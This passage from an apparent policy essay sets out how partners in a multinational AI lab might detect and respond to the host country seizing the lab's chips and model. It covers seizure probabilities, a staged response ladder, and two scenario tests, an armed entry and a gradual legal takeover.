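Suppose there is a 1% chance in a tense month that the host has begun a seizure. Suppose also that the host would replace the guards in half of all seizures but in only 1% of ordinary months. If new guards appear, the chance of a seizure rises to 34%. If the host then refuses an inspection, and refusals are ten times as likely during a seizure, the chance rises to 83%. That would justify destroying the chips if the partners had no other way to stop them from running, but not if a pause was working. The 83% is probably too high, because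 a real break-in at the site could lead the host both to replace the guards and to refuse the inspection.

A more powerful model makes false alarms more dangerous. If the partners would lose 2,000 instead of 200 by facing the host alone, then without a pause they would destroy the lab at only a 20% chance of seizure, and the arrival of new guards would be enough to trigger that. The host might then seize the lab early because it feared the partners were about to destroy it. With a working pause, the threshold would be 45%, and the partners could wait for better evidence.

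### A response ladder

The partners should agree on the steps in advance, because governments may need days to negotiate them in a crisis. This ladder of steps is for the five-member lab, whose licenses last a day and whose key any three members can use.

| Time after the warning | Step | Members needed | How to undo it |
|---|---|---:|---|
| 1 hour | Ask the host to explain, send staff to check, and confirm that the copies abroad are up to date | 1 | Nothing to undo |
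| 6 hours | Refuse new licenses for up to three days | 2 | Issue new ones |
| 24 hours | Withdraw the keys by refusing to send key shares to the site | 3 | Send them again |
| 3 days | Extend the pause, open the model elsewhere and begin penalties | 3 | End the penalties and restart the lab |
| 14 days, or sooner if the lock is failing | Destroy the license-signing key or the chips | 3 | Impossible |

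Withdrawing the keys takes three members because the host could still open the model with any two partners who kept cooperating. The penalties start only on the third day, which gives the host time to back down before it loses all the benefits of membership.

### Test one: a sudden armed entry

A seizure could begin with soldiers entering the site at two in the morning, just after the chips have received their daily licenses. They would cut the cables and take the foreign engineers' phones. The partners would lose contact with the whole site at once, which could also happen in a major network failure.

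The license lock works without anyone making a decision. New licenses can't reach the site, so the chips stop within a day, even if the partners are still arguing.

The ladder does not protect unencrypted weights. The host could copy them in half an hour, before the partners have agreed on a response. If the host has plenty of its own chips, as the United States does, the later steps would hardly matter. The weights would therefore have to be encrypted before the soldiers arrive. The chips should also erase their memory when their licenses expire, because encryption does little to protect a model that is already running.

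The partners could still destroy the signing key even if the host cut the cables. A smarter host would leave the cables alone and force the engineers to report that the night was normal, so that licenses kept arriving. The secret words are meant for this case, but they work only if at least one engineer dares to use them.

### Test two: a six-month legal squeeze

In the second test, the host never sends soldiers. The percentages are assumptions about what well-informed partners would believe at the time.

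| Month | What the host does | Partners' estimate of the chance of a seizure |
|---:|---|---:|
| 1 | Secretly orders the operator to reserve a tenth of the chips | 1% |
| 2 | Introduces security checks that delay foreign engineers' visas | 4% |
| 3 | Replaces the guards after a reported break-in | 12% |
| 4 | Closes one hall to inspectors for repairs | 30% |
| 5 | Appoints a temporary administrator | 65% |
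| 6 | Passes a law that lets a ministry decide who may use the model | 95% |

The chance of a seizure passes the 7% threshold for a pause in the third month. Two partners refuse new licenses, the host produces a police report about the break-in, and no third member will extend the pause. The lab restarts after three days. When a hall closes the next month, the same two governments hesitate because they seem to have been wrong once already. An arbitration tribunal would probably not find an expropriation before the fifth or sixth month.

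By then the host has had 100,000 chips to itself for six months. That is about 18 million chip-days, or 15% of what the four-month training run used. The host's engineers have also had that time to study the locks and copy the code.

The ladder fails worst if the host treats some partners better than others, as France did with Eurodif. If two of the four partners kept good access to the model, the other two could pause the lab for three days at a time but could never withdraw the keys.

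Automatic limits would help. If a room stays closed for 48 hours, a fifth of the foreign staff are absent for a week, or 2% of the computing is unexplained, the treaty could require the lab to stop frontier training until the host fixes the problem. Nobody would have to accuse the host, and the same limits would apply to every member that hosted a site. In this test, the limits could have stopped training in the first month if the license records had revealed the hidden work.

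A patient host could still stay just below every limit. Crossing a limit should never trigger destruction automatically, because a hacker or a rival country could then set it off on purpose.
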